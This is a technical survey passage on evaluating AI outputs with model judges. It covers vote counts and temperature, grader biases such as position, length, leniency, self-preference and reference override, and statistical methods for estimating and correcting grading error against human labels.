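Grading an answer several times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more stable. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and taking the majority of 11 runs raised it to 95%.

The number of runs needed for a particular answer depends on its flip rate. The next table gives the probability that a majority vote produces the judge's more likely verdict, assuming two possible verdicts and independent runs.

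| Flip rate | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 45% | 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |

At a flip rate of 45%, reaching 95% would take about 270 votes. Eleven votes are therefore more than most answers need but far too few for the closest cases. On Yagubyan's 15 least stable tasks, even 50 votes did not reach 95%. Yagubyan suggests starting with five to ten runs and adding more only where the verdict looks uncertain.

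For the closest cases, it may be better to report the grade as undecided than to collect hundreds of votes. If a judge returns "yes" on 55% of runs, 0.55 describes its grading more accurately than "yes" does.

### The case against temperature 0

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 merely to reduce variance. The paper is about the answers of a model being tested, but the argument applies equally well to a judge's verdicts, even though a temperature of 0 seems a cheaper way to get stable grades.

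Suppose a judge grades each answer "yes" or "no", and we want to estimate the overall pass rate. Let x be the probability that the judge outputs "yes" for a particular answer at temperature 1, and suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the uncertainty in the pass rate into "data noise", which comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and "prediction noise", which comes from random outputs on a given question.

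The variance of x across answers is 1/12. The variance of a single random verdict is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. If the judge grades each answer K times and the verdicts are averaged, the total variance per answer is

1/12 + 1/(6K)

At temperature 0, every x is rounded to 0 or 1. The judge then gives the same verdict on every run, but half of the answers now score 1 and half score 0, so the variance across answers rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

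| Method | Variance per answer | Standard error of the pass rate, 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One call at T = 0 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| One call at T = 1 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Average of two calls at T = 1 | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
| Average of four calls at T = 1 | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| Average of eight calls at T = 1 | 5/48 | 3.2 points |
| Exact probabilities at T = 1 | 1/12 | 2.9 points |

In this example, one greedy call is no more precise than one random call. It looks more precise because grading the same 100 answers again gives the same pass rate. Averaging repeated calls at temperature 1 can reduce the random part of the variance, but repeating the greedy call doesn't reduce the variance, because the variation is now between answers.

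Greedy decoding can also shift the pass rate. In Miller's other example, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average probability of "yes" is 2/3, but three quarters of the answers have an x above 0.5, so the pass rate rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0. This shift is an error only if the aim is to measure the judge's average behaviour at temperature 1. Determining whether 67% or 75% is closer to the share of answers that are actually good requires labelled answers.

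The even spread also makes averaging look more useful than it often is. About a third of Yagubyan's tasks had no flips, which suggests that many of a judge's probabilities lie near 0 or 1. If half of them were 0.05 and half 0.95, averaging an unlimited number of calls would reduce the variance only from 0.25 to about 0.20.

Grading more answers usually helps more than grading the same ones repeatedly. With the even spread, four calls on each of 100 answers give a standard error of 3.5 points, while one call on each of 400 answers gives 2.5. But each new question needs its own reference, which might take eight samples and a synthesis. Repeating the judge's call takes much less compute, although it doesn't correct errors in the reference.

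### One greedy call or an average of several

One greedy call is a good choice when a judge outputs a single token and each answer only needs a pass or fail. If the judge outputs "yes" with probability 0.7, a majority vote over many runs at temperature 1 would almost always be "yes", and greedy decoding gives the same verdict in one call. Greedy decoding also makes it easier to check whether a change to a prompt or program has affected the grades, because fewer grades will change for unrelated reasons.

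Averaging the judge's grades over repeated runs is better than greedy decoding for comparing two systems. Suppose the judge outputs "yes" for each of system X's answers with probability 0.55 and for each of system Y's with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding gives X a pass rate of 100% and Y a pass rate of 0%, while averaging gives 55% and 45%. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.55 instead, greedy decoding would give both systems 100% and hide a large difference.

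The same applies when grades are used as training rewards, as in Compute as Teacher, where the model learns nothing from answers that all get the same reward. If a judge's probability of "yes" ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 across eight answers, greedy decoding returns "yes" for all eight, so their rewards are equal. Averaging sampled verdicts would preserve the differences between answers, but with only a few calls it would also add random ones.

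If a judge grades without reasoning first and its token probabilities are available, there is no need to average its grades over repeated runs. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's recommendations, suggests using token probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first, and averaging several sampled answers when it does reason.

Reasoning also weakens the case for greedy decoding, because the greedy verdict may no longer be the judge's most common one. Suppose a judge checks whether an answer about burns agrees with the reference. Its most probable opening might mention a missing detail and lead to "no", while most other explanations lead to "yes". Greedy decoding would then give "no", but several runs at temperature 1 would show that "yes" is more common.

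Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0, with the order of the answers shuffled. Shuffling averages out the influence of order, and without it most of the runs would repeat the same verdict. The figure of 11 votes comes from runs at temperature 1, so it doesn't show how many are needed at temperature 0.

An intermediate temperature is a possible compromise for numerical scores. In Bohacek and colleagues' test, one score at temperature 0.5 was about as repeatable as the average of three at temperature 1, since (1.01 / 0.59)² ≈ 2.9. This requires fewer runs but changes the quantity being estimated, because a lower temperature makes the judge's unlikely scores even rarer.

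Some models don't offer this choice. The reasoning versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, supported only the default temperature of 1 when they launched in 2025. With such a judge, a single grade is always a random draw, and averaging several grades is the main way to get a more stable result.

However, further repeats soon add little. Didenko and colleagues describe an analysis in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, because most of the unwanted variation came from other features of the test. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 compared answers six times, either always in the same order or three times in each order. It agreed with people 60.9% of the time using one order and 62.5% using both.

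## Known biases of model graders

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs reduces random error but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If an answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a judge's scores for it average 8, more runs will only bring the result closer to 8.

A bias that favours only some answers, such as long ones or the judge's own, can also change the ranking. Using a reference reduces some of these biases, does not affect others, and introduces a few new ones.

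### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge's own knowledge can conflict with the reference it receives. To create such conflicts, Lee and colleagues took about 1,000 questions from each of three sets and 452 from a fourth, and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. The replacement was either a random answer of the same type (a person for a person, a number for a number) or a plausible wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote. Thirteen judges then graded two candidate answers against each reference, one giving the original answer and one giving the replacement. The judges needed no knowledge of the subject, because the right verdict depended only on whether the candidate matched the reference.

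The table shows the judges' accuracy on SciQ, the set of science questions, where the effect was largest for most of them.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
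| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 86.9% |

(The first column comes from the runs with random replacements. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did slightly better with the original references in the other runs.)

GPT-4o's main failure was to reject answers that agreed with the reference. With random replacements, it accepted only 14.0% of the candidates that matched. In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate name Bing Russell. GPT-4o marked the candidate incorrect, and its explanation was that the reference must be wrong because the enemy is Shere Khan. A person might well do the same, so whether this is a fault depends on whether the judge is meant to apply the reference or find the truth.

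Larger models did not reliably follow the reference better. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did better than the ordinary ones, although the 4-billion-parameter model improved only slightly with random replacements. Asking an ordinary model to reason helped less reliably. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt, and the next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it still lost on SciQ when they replaced the reference.

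| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with replaced references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Reasoning made the judge more accurate with plausible replacements but less accurate with random ones, probably because it gave the judge more opportunity to recall the right answer. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had used its own knowledge to override the reference. The majority vote didn't help with random replacements because most of the votes shared the same bias.

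Accuracy also fell more when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for those that change quickly. A judge is therefore likely to follow a reference more readily on recent events than on school science.

In another test, Lee and colleagues used only questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. They conclude that judges can follow a reference well when it matches their own answers. But judges followed the original reference about equally well on these questions, even though it contradicted their answers. Perhaps the judges had low confidence in those answers and would have accepted either reference.

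### What happens when a synthesised reference is wrong

The separate figures for each pairing show that a knowledgeable judge protects correct answers from a wrong reference only to a limited extent. The next table gives the share of candidates each judge accepted on SciQ when the reference was wrong but plausible, like most mistakes a synthesiser would make.

| Judge | True answer accepted | Answer repeating the reference's error accepted |
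| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59% | 97% |

All four judges accepted more wrong answers than right ones, so they did worse than chance at identifying the truth. GPT-5 followed references most closely, so it was the worst at identifying the true answer when the reference was false. GPT-4o often rejected both candidates, apparently because it detected that the wrong answer was wrong but gave the true answer no credit.

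If a synthesised reference wrongly names Jupiter as the planet with the most known moons, a judge that can answer the question correctly may reject "Jupiter", but it will probably reject "Saturn" too. The judge's knowledge is more useful when the error is a random replacement for the correct answer, in which case Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 77% of the true answers and 47% of the answers that repeated the error.

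These figures probably understate how often a judge would follow an error in a synthesised reference, because Lee and colleagues kept only the plausible replacements that all thirteen judges had rejected when asked directly. If the same model generates the samples and grades the answers, it will often make the same mistake in both roles.

### The order of answers, scores and references

Position bias means that a judge's verdict depends on where something appears in the prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured it by swapping the order of the two answers in each pair from LLMBar, a dataset in which one answer follows the instruction better. Qwen3 1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, while several versions of MiniMax, a much stronger model, changed 12% to 15%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts (correlation −0.96), but one dataset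 and eight judges can't establish that capability is the cause.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of other parts of the prompt can still bias the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring scale as a multiple-choice question, since the judge picks one of several described scores. All six judges it tested had a statistically significant preference for certain positions in the list, whichever score appeared there. The order of the criteria also mattered when a prompt contained several.

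Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the size of such effects at temperature 0. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers that people had also scored from 1 to 5, they listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores and Qwen3 8B changed 46%. Averaged over all answers, the changes were 0.29 points for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Qwen. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But rank correlation with the human scores was slightly higher with the reversed order, rising from 0.57 to 0.58 for GPT-4o and from 0.51 to 0.52 for Qwen.

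A reference should reduce position bias when it shows which of two answers is better. If the reference is "Saturn" and only one answer names Saturn, their order should hardly matter. If both answers are acceptable, the reference doesn't distinguish between them, and their order can still determine which one the grader chooses.

The position of the reference can also affect a grader's verdict, so Ragas presents the reference and the candidate answer in both orders. When there are several references, their order can matter too. In *Judging the Judges*, shuffling a list of acceptable answers did not change the larger judges' verdicts, but it sometimes changed those of most smaller judges.

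### Length and style

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this by adding fixed, harmless padding to answers. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But a judge's strength isn't the only thing that affects this bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared but not in Skywork, perhaps because of differences in training.

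Some of this preference is reasonable, since longer answers often contain more useful information, and people like them too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour length more than people do, and that made-up citations and rich formatting sway both. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work in which judges preferred answers that expressed no uncertainty. These biases probably have a common cause. Length, citations, tidy formatting and a confident tone often accompany good answers, and they are easier to detect than correctness.

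Whether a reference reduces bias towards longer answers depends on how the judge uses it. Extra paragraphs should have little effect on a judge that checks only the conclusion, but a judge that counts how many of the reference's points an answer covers will favour longer answers, especially if a synthesised reference is fuller than any one sample.

The reference's style may also bias the judge. If the reference has headings and bullet points, a judge grading on overall similarity may favour a candidate with the same layout. Telling the judge to compare only the claims should reduce this effect, though none of these experiments tested that.

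### Leniency towards wrong and incomplete answers

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an agreeableness bias in which judges reliably recognise correct answers but also accept many incorrect ones. A majority vote among judges doesn't fix this, because most of them err in the same direction.

A reference reduces leniency considerably, but some remains. *Judging the Judges* estimated it for judges that compared answers to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, with human references. The estimate assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, choosing "correct" with probability P₊. It therefore accepts a wrong answer with probability

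(1 − P_c) × P₊

and rejects a correct one with probability (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊). For Llama 3 70B, P_c was 0.87 and P₊ was 0.90, so it would accept about 12% of wrong answers but reject only 1% of correct ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the corresponding figures are 9% and 4%. JudgeLM 7B, a model trained for judging, was an exception. Its P₊ was only 0.19, so when it was unsure it usually rejected the answer.

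Most of the difficulty was with incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. In the paper's example, an answer listing the Tudor monarchs gives the last three as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. The human guidelines count this as wrong, but many people would accept it. Some of the apparent leniency is therefore disagreement about how much an answer has to include.

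Judges in other settings also tend to overlook missing parts. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task as complete, and the share was at least 48% for every judge. This leniency could matter more with a long synthesised reference than with a one-word answer key, because candidates would have more opportunities to be incomplete.

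Newer judges make fewer errors but still differ in which kind they make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, each with a verified answer and an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, or about 21 errors per judge. Accuracy hardly changed between a short prompt and a long, detailed one, but the share of errors that involved accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. With the longer prompt, the average judge accepted about 11 wrong answers instead of 17, but rejected about six more correct ones.

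The share of errors that are false acceptances is an imperfect measure because it also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. The labels also depend partly on the judges. Where at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and prompt settings agreed, their majority verdict became the label, so an error that nearly all of them made would have counted as correct.

The choice of judge mattered even more than the prompt. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where twelve models graded each other, the models that received higher grades tended to give lower ones (correlation −0.69). The stricter judges weren't necessarily more accurate, but pass rates from different judges can't be compared without some adjustment.

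### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own or similar-sounding text higher than it deserves. Zheng and colleagues (2023) raised the possibility. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied it with news summaries and reported that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

However, a judge may favour its own text without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, and so is text from similar models. This would explain why judges in some experiments prefer models from their own family or models that behave similarly to them.

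Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may actually be better. If a strong model beats a weak one in 90% of fair comparisons, it should choose its own answer 90% of the time. Researchers therefore look at questions on which the judge's own answer is worse and count how often it chooses that answer anyway.

Even this can mislead, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out. A judge that got a question wrong is probably bad at grading answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad answer from another model and measured the difference:

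self-preference = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning. It gave inferior answers from other models nearly the same chance, so self-preference accounted for only 6.8 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, self-preference accounted for 22.9 of 43.5 points. On a set of reading questions, the self-preference of Qwen 2.5 7B was −6.5 points, so it was slightly biased against its own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments, a judge's general uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

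This is strong evidence that earlier work overstated the problem, but the correction may remove too much. If a judge favours any text that resembles its own, it will also favour some of the replacement answers, and the subtraction will leave that part of the bias out of the estimate. For synthesised references, a preference for similar text matters as much as a preference for the judge's own answers.

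Newer models also differ in whether they score their own texts above or below those of other models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own texts 0.86 points higher on average, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These raw differences don't account for quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

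Another way to control for quality is to have several judges grade the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank that outside judges give it. If the outside judges rank the answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2. Because every judge sees the same text, a model isn't penalised for writing good answers. The method assumes that the outside judges don't share a bias.

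### Related models in several roles

Self-preference can affect grading against a synthesised reference twice, when the synthesiser writes the reference and when the judge applies it. In the early example from *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo did both. It may have relied more on its own answer than on the other two when writing the reference, and it may then have preferred answers that resembled its own writing when judging.

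Even an impartial judge would pass on the bias that comes from making the reference out of one model's samples. The hypothetical model B, for example, matched references made from its own samples more often than model C did, although C was more accurate. If the judge is also related to B, it may give B the benefit of the doubt on answers that match only partly, which would widen the gap. Using an unrelated judge removes only the judge's bias toward B.

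In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurements of how a judge's relatedness to the model it grades affects its judgments. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, and then used the same three models to compare the students. The leakage score for two judges is how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a share of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model judges, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

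The next table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and larger for programming and writing. It was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama.

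The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. The answers therefore carried traces of the teacher, which seem to have influenced the judges' verdicts. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had about the same effect.

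This may not fully apply to synthesised references, because the teacher in *Preference Leakage* influenced the candidates through training, whereas a synthesised reference influences the judge through its prompt. When the students saw four of the teacher's answers as examples but weren't trained on them, the leakage score was slightly negative (−2.7%). But if the sampled model is also a candidate, its answers share a source with the reference, so it doesn't need training to acquire the style.

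A small study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, found no such bias. It had five judges score two small dental-coaching models trained on material from Claude Sonnet 5. None of the judges met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training material. The test used only 200 scenarios, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Does a reference remove self-preference?

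*Reference-Guided Verdict* reports no significant self-preference when judges had human references. Three models (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) answered 100 questions from each of three sets and then judged all the answers, including their own. The references plausibly explain the result, since a judge given the correct answer, Röntgen, is unlikely to favour its own answer of Becquerel.

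The evidence for this is thin, however. The paper makes the claim as a remark in its discussion and doesn't measure self-preference separately. On TriviaQA, Llama's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.87 for Mistral's answers and 0.93 for GPT-3.5's, but only 0.69 for its own, on which the other two judges reached 0.86 and 0.82. This doesn't prove that Llama favoured itself, because it may have been too harsh on its own answers, and kappa is unstable when only about 12 of 100 answers are wrong.

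Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results raise a similar doubt about newer models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the verified answer to every question, yet with every prompt tested, at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that it accepted. The researchers suggest that this may be a kind of self-preference. It may also be ordinary leniency, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because every candidate answer came from Gemini. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that graders favour models from their own family when grading with explicit criteria, so breaking the verdict into smaller questions doesn't necessarily remove this bias.

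A synthesised reference may not remove self-preference, even if a human one does. A human reference helps because its author is independent of the judge. If the judge's own model wrote the reference, grading against it rewards answers that match that model's facts, emphasis and perhaps style. A judge that would otherwise have had no clear preference between two answers may then clearly favour the one closer to its own usual answer. The bias would be hard to notice, because the judge could cite the reference to justify each verdict.

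The risk should be small when the reference is a single number or name that someone can check, and greatest for tasks with many good answers, such as advice and essays, where even a correct reference can mislead a judge.

### The score attached to a reference

Some grading prompts present the reference as an example answer with a particular score, such as 5 out of 5. Li, Dou and colleagues tested how this affects the scores of other answers. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write example answers for scores of 1 to 4, with each model checking the other's work, and used the benchmarks' own references for a score of 5. They showed the judge one of these examples with its score, then had it grade the candidate answer.

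When DeepSeek V3 and two Qwen3 models saw an example with a score from 1 to 4, their grades moved towards that score. If the example had a 2, they gave more 2s. This resembles anchoring in people, whose estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the number, because an example with a score of 2 was also a worse answer than one with a score of 4. Showing the same text with different scores would separate the effect of the score from that of the answer's quality.

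A reference with full marks worked best. It gave the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human scores on both datasets where the researchers tested it, without pulling as many grades towards its own score. It still changed between 35% and 49% of scores compared with grading without a reference, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-4o's scores changed for 46% of answers on BiGGen Bench, and the average change over all answers was 0.56 points. Most of this change was probably an improvement, since the new scores were generally closer to people's, but scores with and without a reference aren't comparable.

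The references labelled as full-mark answers in this experiment came with the benchmarks, and a synthesised reference may not deserve that label. The best synthesised answers in Jayalath and colleagues' tests scored only 0.44 out of 1 on the physicians' criteria for health advice. If a prompt presents such an answer as worth 5 out of 5, a candidate of similar quality will probably get a 5 too. A much better candidate can't get more than 5, and it may get less if the judge treats its additional advice as a departure from the reference. Labelling the reference as one possible answer of unknown quality would be more accurate, but a judge may then have less reason to follow it when it is right.

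## Measuring and reducing the error in the grades

Repeating the procedure shows how much random error the grades contain, even without an answer key. Detecting bias requires information from outside the procedure, usually human judgements.

### Random error from references and from judge calls

Suppose a judge grades one answer from 0 to 10 against a synthesised reference, so the grade depends partly on chance in both the reference and the judge's call. Let s_R be the standard deviation that comes from the reference and s_J the standard deviation that comes from the judge's call. With m references and k calls on each, the variance of the mean grade is

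s_R²/m + s_J²/(mk)

The next table uses s_R = 0.8 and s_J = 0.6, which are illustrative numbers, not measurements.

| References (m) | Calls on each (k) | Judge calls in total | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.32 |

With a single reference, the standard error cannot fall below 0.8, however many times the judge repeats its grading. Spreading ten judge calls over five references, instead of using them all on one, halves the error.

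New references cost more than new judge calls, though. If a reference takes eight samples and one synthesis, it costs about nine times as much as a judge call (assuming all calls cost the same). The most efficient number of calls per reference is then

k = (s_J / s_R) × √(cost of a reference / cost of a judge call)

which is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 here, or about two. If many candidate answers to the same question share each reference, the cost per candidate falls and one call is enough.

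Estimating s_R and s_J takes at least two references and two calls on each. Suppose the grades for one answer come out as follows.

| Reference | First call | Second call | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The variance of each row's two grades is half their squared difference. This variance averages 0.3 over the five rows, so s_J is about 0.55. The five means have a variance of 0.825. This includes half the judge's variance, or 0.15, because each mean averages two calls. Subtracting 0.15 leaves 0.675, so s_R is about 0.82. The mean grade is 6.7, with a standard error of √(0.825/5), or about 0.41. Five references give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 5.6 to 7.8.

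The formula leaves out bias, such as an error that all five references share. It also leaves out the choice of questions, which matters when estimating how good a model is in general. Suppose a model's true scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 questions, and one reference and one call for each, the standard error of the average is √((4 + 1)/100), or 0.22. Unlimited references and calls would reduce it only to 0.20. Extra references and calls are therefore worthwhile when a decision depends on one answer, but they make an average over many questions only slightly more precise.

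More questions don't remove every error either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark needs to be, models a score as a sum of effects from the system, the question, the judge and their combinations. If a judge favours a particular system, the advantage recurs on every question, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. The paper also gives the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect, about 1.96 × √2 × σ. Here σ is the standard error of each system's average, excluding effects that both systems share, such as question difficulty. If σ is 0.2, differences below about 0.55 points could easily be noise.

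Individual grades can also change between runs while the average stays stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun of the judge for Arena-Hard moved the total score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Having the judge return only a label changed the outcome on another 28.2% of prompts and lowered the total by 4.09 points. New criteria that put accuracy first changed a further 6.7% beyond the ordinary variation but hardly affected the total. Without the unchanged rerun, readers could easily have attributed all of these changes to the new setups.

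### Comparing the grades with people's

Repeatable grades may have little to do with quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an example. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two judges scored each answer three times without a reference.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
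| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score (absolute) | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more repeatable than the other judge but less accurate. On maths questions, its correlation with people was only 0.026. The two judges also agreed with each other (0.531) more than either did with people, so agreement between judges, like repeatability, would have been a misleading sign of accuracy. Both judges were small and old by current standards, and GPT-2 is far weaker than any model someone would evaluate today, so the correlations themselves are weak evidence about current judges.

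The nine people agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. Human graders often agree much less. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, a benchmark of German law exam cases, cite research in which many markers graded the same exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. No judge could match all of those markers, so a judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how much the people agree with each other. Measuring that requires at least two people to grade each answer. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges on 534 items that one person had labelled, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a disagreement was the judge's mistake or the annotator's.

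For pass-or-fail grades, the comparison should give separate error rates for good and bad answers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. In the earlier example with 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, the judge's sensitivity was 0.95, with a 95% interval of about 0.88 to 0.98. Its specificity was 0.40, with a wider interval of about 0.22 to 0.61 because there were only 20 bad answers. The 100 labels are therefore too few to establish whether this judge catches a quarter of bad answers or more than half.

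Estimating a specificity of about 0.7 to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 bad answers. If one answer in five is bad, that means labelling about 400 randomly chosen answers. Labelling only the answers that the judge failed would take less work, but would make its measured specificity 100% whatever the true value. Adding bad answers from another source, such as a weaker model, avoids that problem, although the judge may detect a weaker model's mistakes more easily.

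Measuring lenient and strict errors separately can also help identify what to fix. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that a yes-or-no judge with references made 71 errors on 624 answers. Five were too lenient. The other 66 were too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete. Matches could therefore be trusted, but mismatches had to be checked against another source of facts. Synthesised references would probably produce more lenient errors, because they can contain mistakes that a candidate answer repeats.

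To find such mistakes, people should grade the answers without seeing the synthesised reference, which could mislead them as well as the judge.

Numerical scores need to be checked for their level as well as their order. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models' scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove. A consistently strict judge is therefore fairly easy to correct, unlike one that ranks answers in the wrong order.

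### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, they can be used to correct its overall pass rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for use in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and adds an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test and the human labels.

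Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of 1,000 answers. The corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If sensitivity and specificity were estimated from 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by people, the 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given an interval of 57% to 63%, which excludes the corrected rate. About three quarters of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the human labels, so having the judge grade another 1,000 answers would help less than having people label another 200.

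The same 200 labels might be better used to measure the pass rate directly. With 200 randomly chosen answers and a true rate of 50%, the interval would be about 43% to 57%, narrower than the corrected one. Calculations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues imply that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, correcting its verdicts is more precise than using the human labels alone only if both are at least 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

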